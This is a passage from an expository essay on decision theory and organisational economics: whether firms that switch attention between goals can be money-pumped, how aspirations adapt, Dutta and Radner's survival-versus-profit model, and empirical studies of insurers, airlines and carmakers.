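A firm that used either fixed ranking would refuse the first trade, because the smallest-shortfall function falls from −1 to −3 and the function that puts profit first, with a jump at 10, falls from 19 to 7.

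### What the argument assumes

Gustafsson argues that a preference is irrational if it would lead an otherwise rational agent to pay for something it could have kept for free. This argument applies only if the agent knows the whole series of offers in advance, because anyone can lose money to a trader who knows more.

The argument needs several other assumptions, which Gustafsson lists. One is that an agent that prefers one thing to another will pay at least a small amount to get the one it prefers. Otherwise, it could escape every pump by never paying. Another is that only the options still ahead matter to a choice, so the agent doesn't refuse a trade because of what it could have had earlier. Gustafsson also assumes that rationality doesn't depend on luck. If a preference would cause such a loss in some possible situation, it is irrational even if the agent never meets a trader like the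 dean.

He assumes that the agent's preferences stay fixed throughout the series. The firm's do not, because it judges the first trade by market share and the second by profit. Each of its rankings is transitive, whereas the candidate's preferences form a cycle at every moment. The firm's loss is just as real as the candidate's, but it doesn't prove that either of the firm's rankings is irrational.

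A firm that only wants to avoid losses has reason to care how likely it is to meet such a trader. The trader must know which goal the firm is attending to, and under the until-met rule the firm's position may not reveal this. But the trader can find out by proposing small swaps in both directions and seeing which one the firm accepts.

### Protecting the goals already met

The firm could keep its attention rule but refuse any trade that takes a met goal below its aspiration level. This blocks the pump above, because the first trade would cut profit from 10 to 7.

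The safeguard fails under the worst-first rule, however, when both goals are below their aspiration levels. At (8, 7), the firm attends to share and trades 2 points of profit for 2 points of share, moving to (6, 9). Profit is now furthest below its aspiration level, so the firm trades 3 points of share for 2 points of profit, moving to (8, 6). It has lost a point of share, and the safeguard never applied because neither goal was met.

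The firm stopped attending to share at 9, before reaching 10, and nothing protected the 2 points it had just gained. The until-met rule doesn't allow a firm to leave a goal before meeting it. A firm that follows this rule can't be money-pumped, however many goals it has, as long as the safeguard is in place, its aspirations are fixed and there are no outside changes.

To prove this, let *g* be the goal that the firm attends to at its first trade. At the start, *g* is below its aspiration level *k<sub>g</sub>*. Every trade that the firm accepts while it attends to *g* raises *g*. There are two cases:

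- The firm is still attending to *g* when the trading ends. Every trade has raised *g*, so *g* is higher than at the start.
- The firm has turned to another goal. It does this only once *g* has reached *k<sub>g</sub>*, and from then on the safeguard keeps *g* at *k<sub>g</sub>* or above. Since *g* started below *k<sub>g</sub>*, it is again higher than at the start.

Either way, the firm ends up higher on at least one goal than when it started, so it can't return to its starting position or end up lower on some goals and higher on none. The number of met goals also never falls, so a firm with *n* goals switches goals at most *n* − 1 times.

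The proof also covers the fixed-order rule. Under the safeguard, a high-priority goal stays met once the firm meets it, so the firm never has to leave a lower-priority goal unfinished to return to the higher-priority one.

An agent can still lose heavily on the goals it neglects. Suppose the firm is at (8, 7) and working on profit. It would give up all 7 points of share for a hundredth of a point of profit and end at (8.01, 0). Profit is slightly higher, so this isn't a money pump, but the trader has paid almost nothing for the share.

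Gustafsson discusses a similar case for agents with strict priorities. A firm that puts profit first, whatever the odds, would give up a fixed amount of market share for an arbitrarily small reduction in the risk to profit. Gustafsson calls this almost a money pump but concedes that the principle that rules it out may be less plausible than the principle against paying for what one could keep for free.

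The safeguard also makes the firm refuse some very good offers. At (10, 9) it would turn down a move to (9.9, 15), which a firm maximising the smallest-shortfall function would accept. It could also protect its unmet goals by refusing any trade that moves it further from them, but then it would accept hardly any trades.

### Aspirations that move and shocks from outside

The proof requires that once the firm has met a goal, that goal stays above its starting level. If the aspiration level falls, the firm can meet the goal without gaining anything, and the safeguard then protects a lower level.

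Suppose a firm that follows the until-met rule is at (6, 9) and working on profit. Its profit aspiration starts at 10 and then follows Cyert and March's formula with equal weights, so each new aspiration is the average of the old aspiration, the firm's last profit and the profit of comparable firms, which is 4. Its share aspiration stays at 10.

| Event | Profit aspiration | Position | Goal attended to afterwards |
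|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 10 | (6, 9) | Profit |
| Firm gives 2 share for 1 profit | 10 | (7, 7) | Profit |
| First month passes | 7 | (7, 7) | Share |
| Second month passes | 6 | (7, 7) | Share |
| Firm gives 1 profit for 1 share | 6 | (6, 8) | Share |

The firm ends with the same profit it started with and one point less market share, even though it never let a goal it had met fall below the aspiration level for that goal at the time.

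Rising aspirations can remove the protection altogether. If the profit aspiration in the original pump rises to 11 just before the first trade, a profit of 10 no longer meets it, so the firm can trade profit for share and reach (7, 10). Share is now at its aspiration level, so the firm turns to profit. If the share aspiration then also rises to 11, the firm can give 2 points of share for 3 points of profit and end at (10, 8) as before.

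Both examples work only if aspirations move in a particular direction between trades. A trader has to wait for that change or find a way to influence which other firms the managers compare themselves with, so the drain may be slow.

Outside shocks have a similar effect when aspirations are fixed. Suppose the firm is at (10, 9) and loses 0.1 points of profit in a minor accident. It no longer meets its profit goal, so it gives up 3 points of profit for 1 point of share and reaches (6.9, 10). Then it loses 0.1 points of share in another accident and gives up 2 points of share for 3 points of profit, ending at (9.9, 7.9). Overall, the firm loses 0.1 points on each goal from the accidents and 1 more point of share from the trades.

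The firm could prevent this loss by remembering which goals it has met and, after a shock, refusing trades that would move it further from them. It would then need a record of its past as well as a list of current shortfalls.

### Seeing the trades coming

Frederic Schick pointed out in 1986 that a person who sees where a series of trades is leading can refuse to go on. The forum post *Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents* similarly objects that the standard argument treats each choice as if it were the agent's last.

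The usual way to model foresight is backward induction. The agent works out what it would do at the last offer, uses that prediction to decide what to do at the offer before, and so on back to the first. At (10, 9), the firm predicts that after the first trade it would switch to judging by profit and accept the second, which would leave share at 8. It currently judges by share, and 8 is less than 9, so it refuses the first trade.

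Foresight gives less protection to an agent whose preferences form a cycle at a single moment. The rule that ignores small differences on the first goal produced such a cycle, in which the agent prefers A (1, 3) to B (2, 2), B to C (3, 1), and C to A. Suppose the agent has A, and a trader plans to move it to C, then to B, then to A⁻ (1, 2.9), a slightly worse version of A.

The agent would accept the last trade, since it prefers A⁻ to B. The second trade would therefore lead to A⁻, which the agent likes less than C, so it would refuse. The first trade would then lead to C, which the agent prefers to A, so it makes that trade and stops, without paying for anything it could have kept. The philosopher Edward McClennen concluded in 1990 that an agent with foresight avoids the pump in this way.

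Rabinowicz (2000), in *Money Pump with Foresight*, found that a persistent trader can get round this defence. The trader makes three offers, and whenever the agent refuses one, he repeats it at the next stage. The agent will accept the final offer, because it prefers what it would get and no more offers will follow. Refusing at the second stage would therefore leave it one trade earlier in the cycle, with something it likes less, so it accepts there too. At the first stage, accepting leads to A⁻ after three trades and refusing leads to B after two. The agent prefers A⁻ to B, so it accepts all three offers and ends up having paid to get A back.

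This reasoning requires the agent to trust its future judgement even after it has made a mistake, which critics of backward induction find implausible. *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight* (Gustafsson and Rabinowicz 2020) avoids the problem with a different series. The trader offers the agent A⁻ in exchange for A, then B, then C, and leaves as soon as it accepts an offer. The agent would accept C at the end, so at the second offer it would take B, which it prefers to C. At the first offer it therefore compares A⁻ with B and takes A⁻, although it could have kept A by refusing all three offers. Because the trader leaves after any trade, the agent never has to predict what it would do after a mistake.

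Neither series works against the firm with foresight if its aspirations are fixed and no outside event intervenes. While the firm refuses trades, its position and the goal it attends to stay the same. At (10, 9) it can keep a share of 9 by refusing everything, so it will accept a trade only if it expects to end with a share above 9. It may lose a lot of profit, but it can't end lower on one goal without ending higher on the other.

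An agent can lose this protection when its aspirations change. Suppose the firm follows the fixed-order rule, is at (10, 9), and knows its profit aspiration will rise to 11 next month. A trader says he will then offer half a point of profit for 2 points of share. The firm knows it will accept, because it will be attending to profit by then, and the trade would take it to (10.5, 7). Today it is attending to share, so it wants to prevent that trade. The trader offers to drop his plan in return for half a point of share. The firm agrees and ends at (10, 8.5), though it could have stayed at (10, 9) by refusing both offers. A firm without foresight would have refused to give up the half point today.

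Rabinowicz doesn't think such losses prove that the agent is irrational, because a person may have good grounds for an attitude that costs her money. He gives the example of someone who has reason to expect brainwashing that will make her too sceptical about some claim. She is right not to let that future opinion guide her beliefs now, but a bookmaker can offer her bets before and after the brainwashing that together guarantee her a loss. Managers who expect next month's targets to follow other firms' results are in a similar position, since they can foresee a change of standard they don't now endorse.

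### Sticking to a plan

McClennen's remedy was resolute choice, which means adopting a plan and carrying it out even when one would otherwise choose differently. The firm in the last example could decide today to refuse both offers, and then refuse the second next month even though accepting it would raise profit. It would keep its position of (10, 9).

Rabinowicz agrees that a series of trades can't drain a resolute agent, but he denies that a rational agent must be resolute. He suggests that rationality applies to each action separately, not to the whole sequence. He also notes that an agent with cyclic preferences may be unable to choose a plan, since every possible result may be worse than some other. The firm doesn't have this problem, because its ranking at any one moment is transitive.

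Gustafsson examines six versions of resolute choice and rejects them all as answers to the argument. If the agent follows its plan while preferring to depart from it, it acts against its own preferences at that moment. If it changes its preferences to fit the plan, the change implies that something was wrong with the old ones. If the plan makes it unable to depart, the agent had an option to bind itself that wasn't in the original problem. And if it cares about keeping to the plan for its own sake, it gives weight to a past decision whose reasons may no longer apply.

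These objections matter less to a firm than to a philosopher defending cyclic preferences. A firm that signs a contract or requires its board to approve large sales has changed the problem it faces, but it has also kept its money. The safeguard for met goals works the same way. When it stops the firm from buying share at (10, 9), it overrides local evaluation. By Gustafsson's standard, the firm has given up part of its original way of judging offers to escape the pump.

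Planning ahead may be especially useful to an agent that can't compare its options, such as Selten's decision-maker with the plans (8, 8) and (11, 5). She could swap (8, 8) for (11, 5), then swap that for (8, 7.9), and end up with a worse version of her first plan without ever choosing something she liked less than what she had. But she might stop at (11, 5), so a trader can't count on a profit. She can also rule out the loss by resolving never to accept anything worse than a plan she has already given up. Gustafsson objects that once (8, 8) is no longer available, it isn't irrational to accept (8, 7.9). That may be right, but she would lose nothing by keeping her resolution, since it never requires her to choose something she likes less.

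### Safety without a utility function

Even if an agent must avoid money pumps to be rational, it doesn't follow that it must have a utility function. In *On money pumps*, Cubitt and Sugden (2001) formally define invulnerability to money pumps and introduce a requirement they call maximal opportunism. They show that behaviour can meet both while satisfying none of the standard consistency assumptions. To derive a consistent ranking of options, they have to add two further conditions to maximal opportunism.

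The until-met firm with the safeguard shows that an agent can be safe from pumping without being consistent, though it isn't their example and it is a poor opportunist because it refuses good offers. Two such firms with the same position and the same fixed aspirations can make opposite choices, as the two at (8, 8) did earlier, so no function of position and aspirations represents both. But the proof above applies to each firm, so no trader can pump either of them.

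### Whether markets contain such traders

A trader who exploits the firm may have competitors. In the original pump, the rival sells 1 point of share for 3 points of profit, then demands 2 points of share to return the profit. Another rival could gain by demanding only 1.5 points, and a third by demanding 1.2. If competition reduces this demand to 1 point, the firm goes from (10, 9) to (7, 10) and back to (10, 9), so it still trades in a circle but loses nothing.

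In *Safety in Markets*, Laibson and Yariv (2007) proved that no consumer in a competitive market takes part in a series of trades that strictly reduces what she owns. Consumers in their model can have any beliefs, right or wrong, about their future behavior, and any time-separable preferences, meaning roughly that what they consume at one date doesn't change how they value consumption at another. A monopolist could still exploit some of these consumers.

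It isn't clear that the result covers adaptive aspirations, because under them this month's profit affects how the firm values next month's. An earlier version of the paper, Yariv and Laibson (2004), found that when trading is costly, people may lose money through a series of trades, but plausibly only if they misjudge their own future behaviour. A firm that doesn't foresee its next switch of attention makes that mistake. If it loses a tenth of a point of share in fees on each round trip, it will be at (10, 8) after ten rounds, even though nobody set out to exploit it.

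Other ways of choosing remain exploitable in a market. Rubinstein and Spiegler (2008), in *Money Pumps in the Market*, studied people who ask one previous buyer about a lottery and buy it if her experience was good. Suppose a lottery gains $1 nine times out of ten and loses $20 otherwise. It loses $1.10 on average, but nine buyers in ten will recommend it. Rubinstein and Spiegler showed that such people can be exploited through speculative trade in an asset with no value of its own. The result doesn't carry over directly to the goal-switching firm, because these people misjudge what they are buying, while the firm knows exactly what each trade will do to its profit and share.

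How much the firm can lose by reversing a trade depends on what it sells. If it trades a widely used commodity, many companies will compete for its business, so it should be able to reverse a trade at close to the original price. If it sells a whole division to improve its profit and wants the customers back a year later, it may find only one company that can supply them, and that company could charge more than the firm received.

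## Whether competition removes such agents

A firm can go out of business by earning less than its rivals, even if it never meets a clever trader. Many economists have thought that competition removes firms that don't maximise profit. If so, firms that switch between goals should be rare, or should switch only when switching is most profitable.

### The selection argument

Armen Alchian wrote in 1950 that firms that make profits survive and firms that make losses disappear. Milton Friedman argued in 1953 that a firm prospers when its behaviour happens to be consistent with maximising returns, whatever its managers intend, and loses resources when it doesn't. He concluded that economists could assume firms act as if they maximised expected returns. Dutta and Radner (1999), in *Profit Maximization and the Market Selection Hypothesis*, quote both men and point out that Alchian was more cautious,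 because he thought a firm only had to do better than its rivals.

The economist Sidney Winter, who began writing about selection among firms in 1964, tried to describe the process explicitly. Profitable firms reinvest their earnings and grow, while unprofitable ones shrink. In his 1971 model, satisficing firms keep a decision rule while it earns enough profit and look for another when it doesn't.

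Suppose one firm earns 10% a year on its capital, another earns 8%, and both reinvest everything. If they start at the same size, the first is twice as big as the second after 40 years and six times as big after 100. But if the first firm pays shareholders 3% of its capital each year, it grows at only 7% and falls behind. A firm's growth depends on the earnings it keeps, though its owners may care more about what it pays them.

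A firm with market power can also gain by hurting its rivals. Schaffer (1989) showed in *Are profit-maximisers the best survivors?* that a firm may reduce its own chance of survival and still be more likely to survive than its competitors. Suppose two firms each earn 10 until one cuts its prices so far that it earns 8 and its rival earns 5. If a recession then removes the less profitable firm, the price-cutter survives. A firm that sacrifices profit for market share may gain this way without intending to.

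### Why a profit-maximising firm eventually fails

Dutta and Radner's objection to the selection argument doesn't need market power. In the simplest version of their model, a firm has a reserve of capital, which at time *t* is

*Y*(*t*) = *y* + *X*(*t*) − *W*(*t*)

where *y* is its starting capital, *X*(*t*) is everything it has earned so far and *W*(*t*) is everything it has paid out. Its earnings vary randomly, with a mean of *m* and a variance of *s* per year. If the reserve reaches zero, the firm is bankrupt.

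Dutta and Radner define profit as the expected value of all payments from the firm, discounted at the market interest rate. They reject discounted earnings as a measure because a firm that maximised them would never pay its investors anything.

The most profitable policy is to pay investors nothing until the reserve reaches a level *b*\*, and then to pay out everything above it. Adding to a small reserve is worthwhile because it helps protect the firm from bankruptcy. Each further dollar adds less protection, and at *b*\* a dollar is worth no more in the reserve than it would be if paid to investors.

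This policy also guarantees that the firm will eventually fail. Its reserve never rises above *b*\*, and each time it reaches that level, there is some chance that a run of losses will reduce it to zero before it returns to *b*\*. Even if that chance is small, the firm faces it repeatedly until such a run occurs.

A firm that pays out less than it earns on average can escape this fate, because its reserve has no ceiling. If it pays a constant amount *w* per year, and *w* is less than *m*, the probability that it survives forever is

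1 − e<sup>−2(*m* − *w*)*y*/*s*</sup>

Suppose a firm earns $1 million a year on average, with a standard deviation of $2 million, and the interest rate is 5%. *b*\* is then about $8.4 million under Dutta and Radner's formulas. The table compares four policies for a firm that starts with that amount.

| Payments to investors | Expected discounted payments | Chance of surviving forever |
|---|---|---|
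| Everything above $8.4 million | $20 million | 0% |
| $0.8 million a year | $13.4 million | 57% |
| $0.5 million a year | $9.4 million | 88% |
| Nothing | $0 | 98% |

The profit-maximising firm lasts about 120 years on average, so its certain failure may not matter much to anyone alive when it starts.

Dutta and Radner also let managers choose how much risk to take. When the reserve is nearly gone, a profit-maximising manager chooses the projects with the highest ratio of mean to variance, just as she would if she cared only about survival. When the reserve is near *b*\*, she chooses the projects with the highest mean, however risky. She has a single fixed objective throughout, though an observer might conclude that she switches between safety and profit.

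### Investors and new firms

Investors might refuse to finance a firm that doesn't maximise profit, depending on what else they can buy. Suppose the firm in the table also has start-up costs of $1.6 million, so its investors have to provide $10 million. A payment of $0.8 million a year returns about $1.34 for each dollar invested. If the investors can get only $1.30 elsewhere, they will accept this policy even though another policy would pay them more.

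Dutta and Radner prove that some firms will have this freedom if productivity varies enough between firms, or if none of the money invested is lost in start-up costs. The selection argument works in their model only if others can copy the most productive firm instantly and without limit. Investors would then never need to accept less than the maximum.

The argument still fails if new firms keep entering. Suppose ten of the profit-maximising firms in the table start up every year, along with one firm that will survive forever. The number of profit-maximising firms levels off at about 1,200 (ten a year times a lifetime of 120 years). The number of permanent survivors grows by one every year, so they eventually make up almost the whole population. In this example, however, they take about 1,200 years to become the majority, and the model assumes that each new group of firms faces the same conditions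 as the last.

Dutta and Radner mention a 1992 model by Dutta and Sundaram in which firms that aim for survival come to make up most of the population, but the few remaining profit maximisers hold most of the wealth.

They also discuss a model by Lawrence Blume and David Easley, published in the same year, in which people make risky investments and nobody goes bankrupt. The decision rule most likely to succeed there need not fit utility maximisation. A simple case shows how maximising can go wrong. Each year an asset multiplies the money invested in it by 1.8 or by 0.4, with equal probability. An investor who maximises her expected wealth puts everything into it, because the average gain is 10% a year. After ten good years and ten bad ones, she has less than 4% of her money left, even though her utility function is stable. Someone who kept her savings in cash would almost certainly end up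 richer.

### Putting out fires

The survivors in Dutta and Radner's model keep larger reserves, but they don't have to switch between goals. Radner described managers who do switch in his lecture on satisficing, and *On the allocation of effort* (Radner and Rothschild, 1975) gives the full analysis.

A manager is responsible for several activities and can work on exactly one in each period. The performance of activity *i* rises by *η<sub>i</sub>* on average when she works on it and falls by *ξ<sub>i</sub>* on average when she doesn't. The actual changes are random, limited in size, and independent across activities. She survives as long as the performance of every activity stays above zero. When she "puts out fires", she always works on the activity with the lowest performance, as under the worst-first rule.

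Let *a<sub>i</sub>* be the fraction of periods she spends on activity *i*. In the long run, that activity grows at a rate of

*a<sub>i</sub>η<sub>i</sub>* − (1 − *a<sub>i</sub>*)*ξ<sub>i</sub>*

per period. All the activities must grow at the same rate, *g*, because any that fell behind would get her attention until it caught up. Setting the expression equal to *g* gives *a<sub>i</sub>* = (*g* + *ξ<sub>i</sub>*)/(*η<sub>i</sub>* + *ξ<sub>i</sub>*). The fractions add up to 1, so

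*g* = (1 − ∑<sub>*i*</sub> *ξ<sub>i</sub>*/(*η<sub>i</sub>* + *ξ<sub>i</sub>*)) / ∑<sub>*i*</sub> 1/(*η<sub>i</sub>* + *ξ<sub>i</sub>*)

If attention adds 3 points to each activity and neglect costs 1, the growth rate falls quickly as she takes on more activities.

| Number of activities | Share of time on each | Growth rate of each |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1/2 | 1 |
| 3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| 4 | 1/4 | 0 |

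Radner reports that if *g* is positive, the manager has a positive chance of surviving forever, provided that a neglected activity doesn't fall in every single period. If *g* is zero or negative, she is certain to fail, whichever rule she uses. So if any rule gives her a chance of surviving forever, this one does too.

The example suggests why no other rule can do better in this respect. With four activities, the one she works on gains 3 points on average and the other three lose 1 each. The total across all four therefore has no upward trend, whichever she works on, and random changes will eventually take at least one of them to zero. The same argument works when the activities differ, if we first divide the performance of each by *η<sub>i</sub>* + *ξ<sub>i</sub>*.

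The rule also requires very little knowledge. Suppose attention adds 3 points to profit but only 1 to market share, and neglect lowers either one by 1. If a manager divided her time equally, profit would grow by 1 point per period, but market share wouldn't grow and would eventually hit zero. She should spend a third of her time on profit and two thirds on share, which makes both grow by 1/3 of a point per period. A manager who turns to whichever goal is falling short ends up with this division without knowing any of the numbers.

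However, the theorem doesn't show that putting out fires gives the best chance of survival. Suppose profit is at 3 and market share is at 4, and working on either adds 3 points to it. When neglected, profit always falls by 1, while share has a 20% chance of falling by 5, because a large customer may leave, and otherwise stays the same. Both lose 1 point on average when neglected. A manager who puts out fires works on profit, since it is lower, and has a 20% chance of failing at once. A manager who works on share whenever it is at 5 or below, and otherwise on profit, never fails from this position. Helping the weakest comes close to the best policy in Tang and Tsai's problem, but their walkers are all equally volatile.

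### Targets that stop rising

The manager who puts out fires can survive forever because her activities keep growing. A fixed aspiration level can prevent that growth. If a firm follows the fixed-order rule with a profit target of 10, its profit stays around 10 however well it does on market share. If profit can fall even while the firm is working on it, a long enough run of bad luck will eventually take it to zero. The target limits the firm's safety margin much as *b*\* limits the reserve of Dutta and Radner's profit maximiser.

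In practice, a firm with a high enough target might last for centuries. It could also let the target rise after good results, as in Radner's rule for a single goal. If performance under that rule grows on average across periods of search and rest combined, the probability of ever reaching zero shrinks exponentially as the starting level of performance rises. An agent that has lasted a long time is probably well above zero, so it is likely to last much longer.

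### Choosing survival over profit in the laboratory

Dutta and Radner's conclusion requires some people to run firms in ways that don't maximise profit. Oprea (2014), in *Survival versus Profit Maximization in a Dynamic Stochastic Experiment*, tested whether people would do this even when their pay depended only on how much they withdrew.

Each participant controlled an account whose balance rose or fell by a fixed amount five times a second, with rises slightly more likely than falls. Before each round, she chose the maximum balance to keep, and the computer withdrew anything above it for her. If the balance reached zero, she was bankrupt for the rest of the round. Each round ended at a random moment, and she lost whatever was still in the account. She kept her withdrawals even if she went bankrupt, and earned 5 cents for every point withdrawn above 30 in a round. She played dozens of rounds.

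In one version, the most profitable policy also gave participants a good chance of survival, and they moved decisively towards it. In the other, profit and survival conflicted sharply, and participants earned less because they kept too much money in the account round after round.

Ordinary caution about earnings would have led participants to keep less in the account, because money there was at risk and money withdrawn was safe. Instead, they kept too much. In the version with the conflict, the most profitable maximum balance was 7. Oprea calculates in the article's supplement that it would be 4 for a somewhat risk-averse participant and 2 for a more risk-averse one, while someone who couldn't bear any risk should withdraw everything immediately. Changes to the feedback, the odds and the wording didn't remove the bias.

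The experiment makes it more plausible that real entrepreneurs differ in the way Dutta and Radner need. It doesn't test selection, because participants who went bankrupt started again in the next round with a new balance.

### Firms with many goals

A firm's prospects also depend on the alternatives open to its rivals. Ethiraj and Levinthal simulated firms that each make 24 yes-or-no decisions. Each decision contributes a random amount between 0 and 1 to each of the firm's goals, and performance is the average of these contributions. In each of 250 periods, the firm considers reversing one decision and makes the change only if no goal suffers.

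When decisions didn't affect one another, firms with one goal reached a performance of about 0.66, averaged over 250 runs. Firms with two goals reached about 0.58, and firms with eight stayed at their starting level of about 0.5.

A short calculation explains these numbers. With *G* goals, a reversal improves all of them with probability 1/2<sup>*G*</sup>, and the average improvement is 1/3. Performance should therefore settle at about 0.5 + 1/(3 × 2<sup>*G*</sup>), which is 0.67 with one goal, 0.58 with two and 0.50 with eight. We can use similar reasoning to compare other rules for accepting a change.

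| The firm makes a change if | Performance with two goals | Performance with eight goals |
|---|---|---|
| No goal suffers | 0.58 | 0.50 |
| One chosen goal improves | 0.58 | 0.52 |
| The average of all goals improves | 0.62 | 0.56 |

When firms have many goals, one that uses local evaluation does slightly better than one that insists on harming none of its goals, but worse than one that can weigh them all together. Competition would threaten it most if some rivals could weigh all their goals this way. Ethiraj and Levinthal doubt that they can, citing evidence that people struggle to combine even different categories of their own spending.

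They also simulated firms that pursue one goal at a time, this time with decisions that affect one another. Firms with four goals switched every 63 periods, and firms with eight switched every 32. Taking goals in turn improved the performance of both, but firms with four goals saw a sharp drop when they switched, because they undid some of their progress on the previous goal. Firms with eight goals improved less, partly because 32 periods were too few to make much progress on any goal.

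Rotating between goals worked better than staying with one when the goals conflicted, but staying with one worked better when the goals tended to improve together, since progress on it also helped the others. In firms with eight goals, giving each department its own goals worked better than either policy.

The simulated firms changed goals on a timetable, not when they fell short of one, and they didn't compete with each other. The simulations therefore show how well different rules perform, but not which firms a market would remove.

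### Effort and offers

Competition may affect how a firm switches effort between goals differently from how it judges offers. Radner's model gives little reason to think that a firm will disappear because it works on whichever goal is lowest. If the firm also uses local evaluation to judge offers, its losses depend on how often someone exploits this.

Suppose a firm has two goals. In each period, the goal it attends to gains 3 points and the one it neglects loses 1, so the total grows by 2. If traders lead the firm through exchanges like those in the worked money pumps, and it loses 1 point every ten periods, its total still grows by an average of 1.9 points per period and it can survive forever. To stop this growth, the traders would have to take 2 points per period. With three goals, taking 1 point per period would be enough, and with four goals the total would not grow even without the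 traders.

A small loss matters more if growth compounds, but it can still take a long time to remove a firm. If traders reduce a firm's annual growth from 10% to 9.5%, then after a century the firm is still more than 60% as large as a rival that started at the same size and avoided the loss.

Local evaluation can harm an agent even if nobody exploits it deliberately. In Ethiraj and Levinthal's model, firms lost some of their earlier gains whenever work on a new goal had side effects on an old one. A firm whose goals are closely connected might lose more this way than it ever would to a trader.

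Animals rarely meet anyone who offers them a series of exchanges, and the biologists John McNamara, Pete Trimmer and Alasdair Houston argued in 2014 that natural selection can favour choices that look inconsistent, because the options an animal sees now may indicate what food it will find soon.

For example, a bird can eat either a small meal of 2 units in one minute or a large meal of 5 units in four minutes. In a poor area, where it otherwise finds half a unit per minute, it should take the large meal, because the small one would leave three minutes to find another 1.5 units, for a total of only 3.5. In a rich area, where it finds 1.2 units per minute, the same choice would give it 5.6 units, so it should take the small meal.

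Suppose a certain berry grows only in rich areas. A bird that takes the small meal when it sees the berry, and the large meal when it doesn't, gets as much food as it can in both places, even though it seems to let an irrelevant option change its preference. An experimenter could make the bird choose badly by placing berries in poor areas, but the bird loses nothing by following this rule if that never happens.

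## What firms and laboratory subjects are observed to do

Competition may not eliminate firms that switch between goals, so we have to observe firms to learn how common switching is and how it works. If managers take up their goals in a fixed order, a priority ranking with targets describes them best. If they turn to whichever goal has the largest shortfall, a single utility function fits better, such as one that rises as the largest shortfall shrinks. If the targets move and managers judge offers by them, neither description works unless it includes the changing targets.

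### Insurers that want to be bigger

Greve (2008) tested sequential attention on general insurance companies in *A behavioral theory of firm growth*. He proposed that managers compare their firm's size with that of other firms and treat being too small as a problem. Insurers below their aspiration level for size grew more, especially when they had met their performance goals, as we would expect if managers put profit first and turn to size once profit is satisfactory.

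The worst-first rule predicts much the same behavior as the fixed-order rule. According to Hu (2012), in *A Behavioral Perspective on Attention Allocation Among Multiple Goals*, Greve's method records whether a firm has met its other goal, but not how far it has fallen short. When both profit and share are short, a fixed-order firm never works on share, and a worst-first firm does so only when share is the worse shortfall. On average, both kinds of firm therefore respond more strongly to a shortfall in share when profit is on target.

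Growth also costs money, and an insurer with good profits has more to spend. Some of the insurers may have wanted to grow all along and waited until they could afford to.

### Airlines after an accident

Less profitable airlines reacted more strongly to problems with another goal, safety, and spare money can't explain that difference. Gaba and Greve's 2019 study compared airlines' aircraft sales after accidents that left an aircraft permanently unfit to fly. Replacing a suspect model is expensive because the airline sells at a discount and buys at a premium. INSEAD Knowledge's *How Airlines Manage Conflicts Between Profits and Safety* reports that, among airlines with above-average safety records, aircraft sales after such an accident rose by 55% at low-profit carriers and by 29% at high-profit ones. It also reports that, among airlines with below-average records, low-profit carriers were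 50% more likely to sell aircraft than higher-profit ones.

An airline that always put profit first would react less to an accident when profit was below target, while one that always put safety first would react just as strongly whatever its profits. Gaba and Greve's explanation is that managers who miss their targets begin to worry about the airline's survival and then prioritize the goal that matters more for it.

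A single utility function can produce this pattern. Suppose replacing a suspect aircraft model costs an airline 1 point of its reserves, while keeping it carries a 10% chance of a second accident that costs 5 points. The airline's utility equals its reserves, or −20 if it goes bankrupt.

| Reserves | Expected utility of keeping the model | Expected utility of replacing it |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 19.5 | 19 |
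| 4 | 1.6 | 3 |

After an accident, the rich airline keeps the aircraft model and the poor one replaces it, although both have the same preferences. Alternatively, an airline with low profits may need cash more urgently after an accident and sell aircraft to raise it.

Dawn's *Less safety conscious firms* (2015) describes a study of accidents that found a different pattern. Peter Madsen of Brigham Young University examined all large US commercial airlines operating from 1990 to 2007. Accidents were most frequent when airlines were close to their profit targets, and less frequent when they were well below or well above them. The result doesn't fit the idea that a profit shortfall simply draws attention away from safety, since accidents should then be most common where the shortfall is largest. It looks more like a utility function that jumps at the target, because an airline that has almost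 reached its target has the most to gain from a small saving on maintenance. But accidents depend heavily on luck, so they are an indirect measure of what managers attend to.

### Carmakers with three goals

A firm with two goals can only switch to the second when it leaves the first. Hu studied a case with three goals, the fuel economy, safety and reliability of 152 car models sold in the United States between 1980 and 2009. Each model had been on the market for more than ten years and had a rating from 1 to 5 on each goal. Hu used the average rating of cars in the same category, such as small cars or pickups, as the aspiration level, and inferred attention to the goals from changes in the ratings.

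Hu argues that carmakers divide their attention among goals. The law sets minimum standards for safety and fuel economy, so engineers can't abandon either, and managers can move only the effort left over. For example, after a national safety recall in 2010, a Toyota manager said that the company was shifting engineers to safety and that this might slow the development of new cars.

The way attention moved depended on which goals were short.

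| Goal or goals below the aspiration level | Hu's interpretation |
|---|---|
| Fuel economy and safety | Fuel economy gets more attention and safety gets less |
| Safety, with fuel economy on target | Safety draws attention away from fuel economy |
| Fuel economy, with reliability on target | Fuel economy draws attention away from reliability |
| Reliability | No detectable effect on attention to the other two |

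This resembles a fixed order, with fuel economy first, safety second and reliability last. However, the order didn't hold when Hu measured aspirations differently, assuming that above-average cars aimed for the top quarter of their class. Fuel economy and safety then each drew attention away from the other if both fell short. When Hu instead added controls such as company profits and car prices, fuel economy no longer affected safety. Among models with low sales, no goal affected any other.

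Ratings can also change without any shift of attention. A car with an unusually bad reliability score one year will often do better the next, even if nobody has worked on it. Work on one goal can also affect another. For example, a lighter car uses less fuel but may protect its passengers less well. Hu found that when a model's fuel economy was one standard deviation higher, its safety rating the next year tended to be about a third of a standard deviation lower. *Multiple Organization Goals with Feedback from Shared Technological Task Environments*, a later study of carmakers, found that such connections between goals can seriously mislead managers trying to learn from their results. They can mislead an outside observer in the same way.

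### Targets that follow sales

The evidence that targets move is better, because some researchers have observed the targets directly. Luo and Shinkle took sales targets from executives' bonus plans at 388 companies, for a total of 2,109 company-years. In 2016, for example, the bonus of Apple's chief executive depended partly on the company reaching $215.6 billion in sales.

A company's sales target had a correlation of 0.987 with its previous year's target and 0.983 with its previous year's sales. These correlations are high partly because a large company has large targets and large sales whatever formula it uses. The previous year's targets and sales also had a correlation of 0.981 with each other, which makes it hard to work out how much each contributes to the new target.

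Sinha, Bromiley and Joseph, in *Aspiration Adaptation*, used a business game to remove the differences in size. Teams of MBA students ran battery manufacturers that all started from the same position, and set sales targets each year for up to eight years. The analysis covers 336 simulated firms and 1,457 firm-years. In Cyert and March's formula, the three weights lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1, but the estimated weights were quite different.

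| Influence on the new target | Estimated weight |
|---|---|
| Old target | −0.213 |
| Last year's sales | 1.313 |
| Comparison with the industry | −0.320 |
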